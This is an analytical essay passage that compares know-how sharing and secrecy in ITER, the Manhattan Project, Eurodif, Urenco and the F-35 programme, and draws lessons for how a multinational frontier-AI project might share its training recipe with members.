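The lower price is the simplest explanation for the return, so the case is a poor test of whether shared know-how persuades states to join. In the illustrative rule, once the cost is halved from 8 to 4, the state would join under either need-to-know secrecy or sharing among members, because 5 and 10 are both more than 4. Its return alone would therefore not show how much it expected to learn.

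The lower price did not persuade every state to join. The White House listed Canada among the negotiating partners in January 2003, but Canada never signed the ITER Agreement. South Korea and India signed it, though neither was on the list.

### Switzerland is shut out

Switzerland has worked with Euratom on fusion since 1979. It chose to take part in ITER through Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, rather than as a separate member, so its place in ITER depended on its relations with the EU. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a framework treaty for those relations. The Swiss government's *EU-Programme* recounts that the EU then refused to let Switzerland back into its main research programmes. The dispute was not about fusion, but Switzerland's part in ITER depended on the same negotiations.

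Switzerland lost its seat on the governing board of Fusion for Energy and its indirect voice in the ITER Council. Swiss firms and laboratories could bid for new ITER contracts only if nobody in the member countries had the necessary skills. "We can't send people down to ITER," Ambrogio Fasoli, the director of the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, said in Swissinfo's *EU-Swiss political deadlock throws shadow over nuclear fusion research*. Being unable to send people probably hurt Swiss know-how more than losing any single contract, because so much know-how moves with people.

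The exclusion was only partial. ITER honoured existing Swiss contracts, and Fasoli's centre stayed in the European fusion research network through a German institute. ITER's staff also let Swiss researchers into some meetings because the Swiss had special know-how, although Fasoli expected someone to stop this eventually. This is a small example of the problem that Tol and colleagues described, because the people at ITER who were supposed to keep the Swiss out wanted their help.

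Accounts of the effect on industry differ, sometimes within one paper. In *Role of Swiss Industries in New Era of Fusion Energy*, Bruant Gulejova writes that ITER's Swiss suppliers struggled to stay active after 2021, but also that makers of specialised equipment, such as precision mechanics and vacuum technology, did business continuously with ITER and CERN. Both can be true if the firms that kept their orders were the ones ITER could not easily replace. This would fit the rule that allowed Swiss firms to bid where ITER's members lacked the skills.

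Bruant Gulejova also thinks Swiss firms missed "crucial information exchange", and asks for special measures to help them catch up. The paper grew out of a meeting of fusion researchers and industry representatives, who are likely to want more support. But the complaint is plausible, because Fusion for Energy changed its industrial policy while Switzerland was away. From 2023 it put more effort into preparing European firms for a future fusion market, partly through a programme to take technologies from early research towards commercial use. Switzerland returned in 2026, so it missed the start of this work.

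The Swiss government could replace some of the money, but not the board seat or the right to bid. In one year of the exclusion it set aside up to 400 million francs for researchers who wanted to take part in the EU's research programme, and it also funded digital technology and fusion, according to Swissinfo's *Horizon Europe*.

Switzerland and the EU signed a new agreement on 10 November 2025, and Swiss membership of Fusion for Energy resumed less than two months later. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes* (2025), the ministers stressed at the signing that cooperation would help Europe compete in research and innovation. Official descriptions of Swiss participation in ITER concentrate on practical rights. ITER (2025) lists staff posts, calls for tender and agreements with Swiss institutions. Salzarulo (2026), in the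 government newsletter *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research*, also mentions the board seat.

Know-how comes up in the newsletter mostly in an interview with Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy. He says start-ups and other fusion organisations will benefit from the "learning curve" his agency has gone through, and he recommends its training scheme to Swiss graduates. Lachaise has an interest in making membership sound attractive.

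The EU withheld research benefits from Switzerland, a much smaller neighbour, for about five years in a dispute about something else, and then reached a wider settlement. This looks like successful issue linkage, but we can't tell from this case whether access to ITER alone would have changed a Swiss decision. Fusion was only one part of what Switzerland had lost. The EU's general research programme, Horizon Europe, was worth about €100 billion, and the settlement also covered other subjects, including health.

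Switzerland's return was also incomplete in some fields. *Formally sealed Switzerland is back in the European research network* (2026), by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, says Switzerland's ITER membership was due to resume on the old conditions. But the EU still reserved its calls for proposals on cybersecurity and semiconductors for EU and European Economic Area countries, so Switzerland paid to join a programme without getting access to its most sensitive parts.

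### Britain stays out

Britain also took part in ITER through Euratom, and lost its place when it left the EU. The post-Brexit trade agreement allowed for its return, but a dispute over Northern Ireland held up British access to the EU's research programmes. In September 2023, after the two sides had settled that dispute, the British government chose to join Horizon Europe but not the Euratom programme. It promised up to £650 million for its own fusion programme until 2027, and said the British fusion sector preferred this.

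Britain's case is a better test of the appeal of fusion membership than Switzerland's. Switzerland regained its place in ITER as part of a large package, whereas Britain accepted the general research programme but turned down the fusion part, knowing that its firms could not win new ITER contracts.

The sector's preference is some evidence against the view that know-how is a strong reason to join. British laboratories and companies would have received whatever know-how membership offered, yet they apparently thought a domestic programme would do more for them. But they were not neutral, since they could expect to receive much of the £650 million.

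Britain also had less to learn than most countries. It hosted the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak near Oxford that scientists used to test ideas for ITER. In a record experiment announced in February 2022, it produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy in five seconds, according to Swissinfo. In the joining rule, n was already high for Britain because it had people who could work out much of the physics and engineering without ITER's help.

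Timing may also have mattered. By 2023 ITER's members had placed most of the large manufacturing contracts, and the firms that won them had gained much of the experience of making the reactor's parts. A country that joined then would have paid for the reactor with less chance to learn from building it. Britain's decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done in 2006, when the work was still available.

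### Contracts, prestige and diplomacy

It is hard to separate the appeal of know-how from the appeal of contracts because firms gain so much know-how by carrying contracts out. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland paid the EU 274.5 million francs for its part in Fusion for Energy and ITER between 2007 and 2020, and Swiss businesses won contracts worth 190 million francs between 2007 and 2019. The contracts were worth about 69 centimes for each franc paid, and most of a contract's value goes on wages and materials, not profit. Contracts alone therefore can't explain why Switzerland wanted to return. It must also have valued the research, the know-how, its say in decisions or its relations with the EU, but the figures do not show which.

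Official estimates of the benefits do not separate them either. Lachaise told Salzarulo that Fusion for Energy's spending of nearly €5.6 billion between 2018 and 2024 had added an estimated €5.95 billion to the economy and supported 5,600 extra full-time jobs a year, compared with no spending. Almost any spending on that scale would create jobs. A better comparison would be spending the same money on a national fusion programme, which is the choice Britain faced.

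The evidence for prestige as a motive comes mostly from remarks. Bush called ITER "an incredibly important project to be a part of", according to AIP's *The Bush Administration’s Views on ITER* (2003). Fasoli complained that exclusion was not only about money but about "not belonging to the effort that the whole world is belonging to". He also worried that Switzerland would become less attractive to researchers from abroad. Prestige can bring know-how, because good engineers want to work on the best-known project.

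ITER had a diplomatic purpose from the start. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev promoted it during the Cold War, and Coblentz, ITER's spokesman, still described it to Swissinfo as "a deliberate attempt by countries with different ideologies to physically build something together". Robinson concludes from his interviews that people who want to launch such projects should be ready for shifts in the core interests of major powers. The American return fits this fairly well, since the technology on offer had changed less between 1998 and 2003 than the price and the White House's interest in energy security. States can also lose membership for diplomatic reasons, as Switzerland did.

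Public statements may understate how much know-how matters to governments. Ministers speak to voters, who care more about energy and jobs than about licences, and a government that hopes to learn from a rival's industry has good reason not to announce it. The way Japan and China bargained over ITER's components is better evidence that they wanted know-how. However, both had already joined by then and were negotiating over what they would get for their money.

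Shared know-how seems to be a secondary reason to join ITER. It did not keep the United States in when the price was $10 billion, or bring Britain back when a domestic programme was available. It probably matters most to a country that wants a fusion industry, cannot easily build one alone and joins early enough to make some of the difficult parts. China and South Korea in the mid-2000s fit that description much better than the United States or Britain.

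## What happened when joint projects kept know-how from their own members?

Governments have stayed in joint projects that kept valuable know-how from them, as long as they could count on getting the product. When they couldn't, some built their own. Britain developed an atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing most of its research in 1946. Iran helped pay for a French uranium enrichment plant, never received any fuel from it, and ended up enriching uranium at home. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the F-35 fighter programme, but stayed once the Americans assured it that it could maintain and upgrade the aircraft.

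### An ally on a need-to-know basis

Britain was ahead in atomic research at first. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of British scientists, described how to build a uranium bomb, and the government passed their report to Washington. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm.

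A year later the British badly wanted a joint project. The Americans had begun the Manhattan Project, while wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, feared that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in June 1942 to share information without restriction, but did not write the agreement down. Kimball (2007) explains in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* that the officials running the American project could therefore be ignorant of the agreement, or pretend to be.

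In a December 1942 letter, James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, argued for cutting the British out of most of the work on the Manhattan Project (Wellerstein 2012, *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*). He thought allies should share military secrets only if it helped them win the current war. Britain was not producing any of the explosive material, so learning how to make it would not help. By this reasoning, the British would be told nothing about bomb design, reactors or plutonium. Conant thought Canada might withhold heavy water and uranium ore in response, but that the United States could manage. The main advantage he saw was that the Americans could control secrecy more easily.

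Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, described the resulting policy similarly, saying that information would go to people "who need it and can use it now" for the war effort. The policy applied need-to-know secrecy to a whole partner government.

Postwar business also mattered. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), from the National Security Archive, put the cost of the American programme at about $400 million and said a laboratory had shown that atomic power was feasible. The historian Robin Edmonds, quoted by Kimball, wrote that the Americans suspected the British of trying to profit cheaply from an American enterprise, while the British suspected the Americans of wanting a monopoly. Both suspicions seem reasonable, since the Americans were paying for nearly all of the work and some of the officials who opposed sharing expected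 to return to big business after the war.

In February 1943 Churchill complained in a telegram to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the Americans wanted to know about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". In May he arrived in Washington with studies of an independent British bomb project. The threat was rather weak, since Anderson had already told him that Britain could not build the necessary plants during the war. Roosevelt gave way anyway, and the two leaders signed a written agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943.

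### The Quebec Agreement

The agreement provided for freer sharing of research than of engineering know-how. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) promised "full and effective interchange" of research between people in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, it promised only "ad hoc arrangements", subject to the approval of a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The committee's members and their immediate technical advisers were supposed to share everything with each other. Britain also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American President considered fair.

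On paper, the agreement limited what individual scientists could learn but let a few British representatives see the whole project. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the ad hoc clause to control what the British learned about the plants. His biographer, Robert Norris, makes this point in a comment on Wellerstein's article. British scientists learned a lot about plutonium at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but saw almost nothing of Hanford, the site that produced the plutonium. James Chadwick, a leading British physicist, visited Hanford once. The Canadians had their own uranium and laboratories, and Groves more or less excluded them from American information.

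Britain did get some control over the bomb's use. Neither country could use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and the United States respected this in 1945, when Britain formally authorised the attacks on Japan, according to *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023). In practice this right gave Britain less control than it suggests, because Churchill had told British officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided.

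Churchill knew the terms were poor but thought Britain could not get better ones. In May 1944 he told his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us". That September he and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries ended it. The promise appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*; "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement and died seven months later.

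### The McMahon Act and a British bomb

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history later written by a State Department official named Arneson, describes the dispute. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science, and that he had not understood the memorandum to oblige the United States to help anyone build a plutonium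 reactor.

American officials also objected because they thought they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset talks on international control of the atom. And they worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack.

In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked for the project in Montreal. Congress was then debating Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy, which originally allowed some international exchange of scientific information. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information". The bill became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which covered civilian as well as military information and allowed the death penalty for passing it on. Congress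 passed it without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, because it did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, without inviting the main economic ministers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly", and he also wanted a British flag on the weapon. British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos, despite the McMahon Act. One of them, William Penney, led the work on the British design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

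Britain had reasons to build its own bomb besides American secrecy. In 1941 Cherwell warned Churchill against relying on the Americans for enriched uranium. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was averse to putting himself "completely at his mercy". Churchill told Roosevelt in February 1945 of a proposal for a British bomb after the war, and British planning for plutonium production began that September, 11 months before the McMahon Act. More sharing would probably have made the British bomb quicker and cheaper to build. The Americans could have made it unnecessary only by offering Britain bombs, or a say over American ones that it could trust.

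Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to a new deal that gave the United States most of the ore and ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's right of consent. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, which the Americans then interpreted narrowly. The Americans got the better of this trade because they could keep the ore they received, while Britain depended on their continued cooperation each time it requested information.

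The best evidence for Conant's view is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. If Conant had kept the British out of bomb design, Fuchs would not have been at Los Alamos. But the project would also have lost the British team's work, which Wellerstein says was a major contribution to the bomb. How much Britain contributed overall is disputed, as the title of Lee's *"Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?"* (2022) suggests.

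The McMahon Act came too late to stop Fuchs from giving away what he had learned during the war, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But the act probably protected later American work. After the war, Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. Full cooperation would have put new American results within reach of both men. Fuchs's confession in 1950 ended what little chance there was of a joint programme.

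Britain and the United States made a lasting agreement to share nuclear technology only in 1958. By then the Soviet Sputnik satellites had frightened the Americans, and Britain had its own bombs, which gave it more to offer. Building them was a slow and expensive way to regain access to American know-how.

### Eurodif sells fuel without the technology

Civilian nuclear power raises a similar problem. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. Bombs usually need about 90 percent. The same methods can produce both, so a country that learns to enrich uranium for electricity has learned much of what it needs for a weapon.

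In Eurodif, a joint venture founded in 1973, several countries financed one large plant in France and bought enriched uranium from it, but France ran the plant under French law and kept the technology to itself. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, this arrangement minimised the risk of partners diverting technology or nuclear material. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to divert fuel to a secret weapons programme.

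The other shareholders were Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sofidif, a company that France and Iran owned together. Sofidif held 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran held 40 percent of Sofidif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so Iran indirectly owned a tenth of the venture. The Shah's government lent $1 billion for the plant in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

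France may have promised Iran more than a share in an enrichment business. Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* reports that their 1974 agreement covered the training of Iranian scientists and "Iran's access to the uranium enrichment industry". That phrase could mean access to technology or only a share in a business. The Eurodif arrangement gave Iran only the share.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then spent more than a decade trying to get its loan back. At the end of 1991 Iran settled with France and received $1.6 billion, including interest. The interest came to roughly 3 percent a year over 17 years, well below inflation. By then Iran wanted the fuel after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

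Iran still held shares in Eurodif, but in April 2007 the French foreign ministry told journalists that under the 1991 accords Iran had no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium from it. France was also blocking Iran's dividends because of United Nations sanctions, so even the financial benefit of membership depended on France's continuing consent.

Iranian officials use this history to argue that their country has to enrich its own uranium. The argument has some force, but the United States accuses Iran of seeking a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies. Seed Daily notes that Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above what power stations use. The dates also weaken the argument, because Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987, four years before France refused the fuel, though the long quarrel over Eurodif may have encouraged Iran to seek them.

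Eurodif worked better for the other partners. By the early 2000s it supplied fuel to almost 100 reactors around the world, and Belgium, Italy and Spain did not build commercial enrichment plants of their own. But according to Arms Control Today, partners without access to the technology may struggle to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a newer process. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, which consumes enormous amounts of electricity. In 2003 Areva, the French state company that ran Eurodif, agreed to buy half of the firm that developed Urenco's more efficient centrifuges. A partner that knew little about enrichment would have been poorly placed to press France to switch sooner.

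### Urenco shares its centrifuges and loses them

Urenco, unlike Eurodif, shared its technology among its founders. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to develop gas centrifuges together. These fast-spinning cylinders separate lighter uranium from heavier uranium. Because all three countries shared the technology, none of them depended on a single host the way Eurodif's partners depended on France.

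In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm subcontracted to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate German documents about a newer centrifuge. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan built centrifuges from the designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Iran, which had paid for a share in Urenco's rival Eurodif, obtained designs from the network in 1987 and learned to enrich uranium from the technology stolen from Urenco.

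Sharing among members contributed to the theft. Khan could read the German documents in the Netherlands because the three founders were pooling their work, and a leak in one country exposed them all. But lax control over individual employees mattered at least as much. A purely Dutch project might have hired the same subcontractor and lost its own designs. Urenco could have limited what a subcontractor's translator saw without keeping anything from the British or German government.

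The founders stayed together, and Urenco is still one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium. The leak hurt other countries more than the founders, which may help explain why Khan was able to take so much. A project's members have less reason to pay for tight security if a leak would mostly harm outsiders.

The two ventures also show that a government that changes its mind can withhold a product more easily than it can take back know-how. France could refuse Iran fuel in 1991, 12 years after the revolution, by not shipping it. The Dutch had nothing comparable to withhold from Pakistan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of trying to obtain secret information, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Neither ruling affected the centrifuges Pakistan already had.

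This gives the country that holds the technology a strong reason to share only the product, and its partners a reason to ask for the know-how early. Each side can see what the other is doing, and they will find it hard to agree unless they trust each other or the partners have no alternative.

### The F-35 and "operational sovereignty"

The F-35, originally called the Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth aircraft that the United States developed with eight partner countries, which joined at three levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes the programme as a model for an allied AI project. It says the levels reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, its ability to bid for subcontracts and its place in the queue. The programme therefore offered more know-how to countries that paid more, unlike ITER, where every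 member has the same rights.

Britain was the only partner at the top level. It committed $2 billion to developing the aircraft in 2001, according to BBC News' *US and UK clash over fighter jet* (2006), and planned to buy 150 of them, partly to fly from two new aircraft carriers. But American export controls restricted what even Britain could learn, especially about the software. The Washington Times (2006) reported that unless Britain had full access to the software, the aircraft would effectively stay under American control and someone could "switch off" British planes without warning. A more likely problem was that if British pilots found a weakness during a war, Britain might have to wait for the Americans to fix it.

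On 14 March 2006 Lord Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, took the complaint to Congress. He warned that without the technology, "we will not be able to purchase these aircraft". Australia's officials gave a similar warning, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Drayson asked for "operational sovereignty", meaning that Britain could use, maintain and upgrade its aircraft without needing American permission, but not for enough know-how to build a stealth fighter.

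Britain's threat to leave was somewhat credible. Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout* reported that British officials had told The Sunday Times they had instructions to prepare alternatives. But Britain had planned its carriers around this aircraft, so leaving would have meant finding another that could fly from them.

President Bush and Tony Blair settled the matter in principle a couple of months later, while officials were still working out the details. They said in a joint statement, quoted by FlightGlobal, that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft. On 12 December Drayson signed an agreement on production, support and later development, saying he had received the "necessary assurances". The agreement did not formally commit Britain to buy, which left it some leverage. "Our Plan A is to buy the Joint Strike Fighter," Drayson told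 reporters, according to DefenceTalk. All eight partners had signed by early 2007.

In the settlement, Bush and Blair promised that Britain would be able to do certain things, but not that it would receive particular information. The dispute resumed in late 2009, when the United States said it would not give any partner the source code, the human-readable version of the software. Britain, Australia and Canada later set up a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida, where they can update the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. This gives them a good deal of practical control, but they exercise it on American soil with American tools. It is doubtful that this amounts to "complete operational sovereignty", the phrase Britain used in December 2006, according to The Independent.

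It is hard to say what the restrictions protected. By 2009 hackers had reportedly copied a large amount of the aircraft's design data from contractors' computers, though not the most sensitive files. Keeping the source code from Britain would not have prevented that theft. But it meant fewer places held the code, which probably reduced the risk of a leak or theft. It also gave American firms an advantage, because partners had to return to them for major upgrades.

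The partners seem to have stayed mainly because they wanted the aircraft. No other Western country was offering a comparable stealth fighter, and the partners had all already put money into this one. Their firms also wanted work on the production run, which was expected to be very large. For some partners, this work mattered more than the secrets. Norway, which had invested $125 million, threatened to leave unless its firms got more contracts, according to DefenceTalk's *Britain fights for larger stake in JSF*.

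Turkey's experience shows the risk they accepted. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had paid towards the aircraft and its firms had made parts for them, but the United States kept the jets built for Turkey. The United States had a serious reason, since it feared the Russian system would gather data on how to detect the F-35. Turkey still ended up much like Iran, having paid for a product that a more powerful partner decided not to deliver.

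### When members accepted the product

| Member | Product on offer without the know-how | Could it make its own? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1947 | None | Yes, with scientists back from Los Alamos | Built a bomb |
| Belgium, Italy and Spain, from 1973 | Reactor fuel | Probably, at great expense | Bought the fuel |
| Iran, late 1980s | None, during the dispute with France | Only with foreign designs | Began work on centrifuges |
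| Britain, 2006 | Aircraft, with assurances about upgrades | Not in time for its carriers | Stayed in the programme |

Under the simple rule for joining a project, fuel and aircraft are among the other benefits of membership, which can outweigh a lack of know-how. The partners in Eurodif and the F-35 programme paid even though they knew they would not learn everything. Britain had no such product to weigh against the know-how it had lost, because nobody was offering it a bomb in 1947.

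The purpose of the product also seems to matter. A power company can buy uranium elsewhere if a delivery is late, and Eurodif was not the only supplier. A government that needs a weapon in a crisis has no time to find another seller, and it may disagree with its supplier about that same crisis. This is probably why Britain asked for much more control over its fighters than Belgium did over its fuel.

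A partner that resents secrecy also needs the ability to build an alternative. Britain resented its treatment at least as much in 1943 as in 1947, but it accepted the Quebec Agreement because it could not build the plants during the war. By 1947 it had experienced scientists, a stock of uranium and no war to fight. Secrecy may therefore seem to work for years while a partner has no other option, then fail once it gets one.

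These are only a few cases, and all involve weapons or technology close to weapons. Prestige and fear of attack would have pushed Britain and Iran towards their own programmes even if their partners had shared more. Governments that complained are also easier to find than those that quietly decided not to join.

A government can also accept depending on a partner for one product and still try to avoid it for the next. Once Britain could make its own nuclear warheads, it was willing to buy American missiles, first Polaris and then Trident, to carry them. But it is seeking more independence in fighters. In December 2022 Britain and Italy, both partners in the F-35, agreed with Japan to develop a new combat aircraft, partly so that they could modify it themselves.

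## What would a joint AI project lose by telling members only what they need to know?

A joint AI project that told members only what they need to know would lose most of its value as a place to learn. Members could still use the finished model, and they might get contracts and a vote. But a government that wanted its own people to learn how to build advanced AI would have little reason to pay. Secrecy would mainly hurt countries that can't yet build the most capable systems. Countries that already can may well insist on it, so no single rule about sharing knowledge is likely to suit every member.

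### The case for secrecy

Thieves could want a project's research as well as its model weights. According to *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, even work on making AI more reliable would be valuable enough to attract spies and thieves.

Every full copy of the weights adds to the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance of at least one leak is

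1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 13 percent with seven copies and about 40 percent with 25, one for each of CERN's member states. Real leaks would not be independent, since members may run the same flawed software and a spy would pick the member with the worst security. Still, a project that keeps a single copy and lets members use it over a network has much less to guard.

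Misuse is a separate problem, because a member could do harm with a model it holds legitimately. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that an international body set up to spread the benefits of advanced AI might also spread dangerous technology. In 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) cite that decision in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, and expect national security agencies to press for an end to public releases once openly available models become as capable as Claude Opus 4.

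A member could also leave and build a rival system. ITER lets a departing state keep its licences, which does little harm when the knowledge concerns magnets. Under the same rule, a government leaving an AI project might keep the knowledge needed to build one of the world's best models, or a model that could help it design the next one.

The cost of training limits this danger. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run, which cost about $480 million in 2025, will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. A small member such as Luxembourg will not spend that much alone. The large members are the most able to build a rival, and they are also the ones whose money and chips the project most needs.

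These are good reasons to guard the weights closely. They are weaker reasons to keep the project's training methods from member governments, and they give almost no reason to hide safety test results from them.

### Six things members could lose

| Benefit | Does ITER supply it? | Does CERN supply it? | What need-to-know secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe for the technology | Largely, except suppliers' older trade secrets and undocumented experience | Scientific results in full, to everyone; technology less freely | Nearly all of it |
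| Industrial learning | Yes, through making components | Yes, through demanding contracts | Most of what concerns training models |
| Trained staff who return home | Yes | Yes | Part, and more for small members |
| Independence from a single supplier | Partly, since members can use what they learn in their own power plants | Anyone can use published results without asking | Most of it, unless members hold the weights |
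| The ability to check the work | Yes | Yes | Part, since inspectors could restore some |
| Recruits who want to publish | Partly | Yes | Part, depending on what the project still publishes |

### The training recipe

Abecassis and colleagues make a detailed recent case for sharing. The 29 authors, who include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want "AI bridge powers" to develop frontier models together. They use the term for countries that have good researchers and useful data and computing power, but not enough to keep up on their own with the United States and China. They report that in October 2025 the United States had computing clusters equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them.

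The memo says any agreement must protect the intellectual property participants already own and provide for sharing what they develop together, including "industrial secrets". This is close to ITER's distinction between background and generated intellectual property. The memo also says members could regularly share research findings. It doesn't settle how much a member could see of work that the project considered dangerous, and it asks designers to consider national security when deciding who participates and how.

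A member that had the whole recipe could train smaller models for its own purposes, adapt the large one with some confidence, and judge what companies were trying to sell it. If the project collapsed, the member could take that knowledge to new partners. Under need-to-know secrecy, a country whose engineers cleaned the training data would learn only how to do that.

A joint AI project could share its know-how more completely than ITER does. Much of a training recipe exists as files, such as code, settings, lists of data sources and logs of failed runs. A project can send all of that to every member in a day, which is also why a leak would be so damaging. Nobody can send what a Korean factory learned from drawing superconducting wire in the same way. Members of an AI project would therefore lose more from secrecy than ITER's members would, because some of ITER's know-how couldn't be shared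 anyway.

Some of the recipe would still be in people's heads. An engineer may recognise from the first hours of a training run that something is wrong, without being able to write down a rule for spotting it. A member that wanted this knowledge would have to send people to work on the runs.

### Why ITER's licences are a poor fit

ITER's treaty works best for patents, which frontier AI developers mostly don't use. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets to avoid revealing crucial technical information. A patent office usually publishes the method after 18 months. By then the method may be out of date, or every competitor may be using it. The owner would have trouble proving that competitors were using it, since they train their models inside their own data centres.

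Suppose a Polish engineer in a joint project finds an order for feeding data to a model that cuts the cost of training by a tenth. If the project patented the method, a Finnish laboratory with a licence could read the patent and start work. If the project keeps the method secret, the laboratory won't know what the method is, even with a licence. It will also need the code, the test results and probably a few conversations with the engineer.

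So a treaty for a joint AI project would need a duty to disclose first and licences second. ITER's duties are weakest on disclosure, because they leave out undocumented know-how and give members no firm right to suppliers' older trade secrets. Those gaps are tolerable at ITER because members also learn by making magnets and vessel sectors. With the same gaps, members of an AI project could miss out on most of what they joined to get.

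Old knowledge would also be harder to separate from new. A joint project would probably start from some company's existing code, which its staff would change every day. The company would have good reason to call the result an improvement to its own property. ITER's suppliers have the same incentive, but a magnet coil has a drawing and a delivery date, which make it easier to tell what is new. An AI project could reduce the problem by recording what each participant brought on the first day, or by writing its own code from the start, which would be slower.

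Sharing secrets among governments is also legally risky, because one careless member could lose a trade secret's protection for all of them. Members would have to agree on common security rules, which some would find expensive.

### Firms and returning staff

At ITER and CERN, firms learn by solving hard problems for the project. It is less clear which firms would do this in an AI project. The chips would come mostly from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so a European or Canadian project would teach its members' firms little about making them. Those firms could instead learn to run very large clusters without constant failures, prepare data and adapt a general model to a particular job.

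Secrecy affects some of these activities more than others. A construction company can build a data centre, and an energy company can power it, without knowing about the models. A company that adapts the models needs to know more about them. It can do some of that work through a network service that keeps the weights hidden, but it learns less about why an adaptation works or fails. The hope in the memo is that members' firms will concentrate on this later stage while the partnership pays for the expensive early training, but this depends on giving the firms fairly deep access.

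Abecassis and colleagues also favour a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. This makes sense technically, but most members would have no large facility at home and would depend on their staff to bring the know-how back. They mention federated learning as a partial answer. Computing centres in different countries train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model. This protects the members' data, but the usual version gives each centre a copy of the model, so it doesn't reduce the number of places where the weights could leak.

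Need-to-know rules would limit what returning staff could teach their colleagues, and small members would lose most. Suppose a project divides its work into ten compartments and places each engineer in one of them at random. The number of compartments that a member's n engineers can expect to cover between them is

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Two engineers would cover about two compartments, seven would cover five, and twenty would cover nearly nine. A large member, but not a small one, could therefore put together most of the recipe by questioning its engineers after they came home, if they were willing to talk. Britain did something like this after the Manhattan Project, where its scientists had worked under strict rules but still learned enough to build a bomb.

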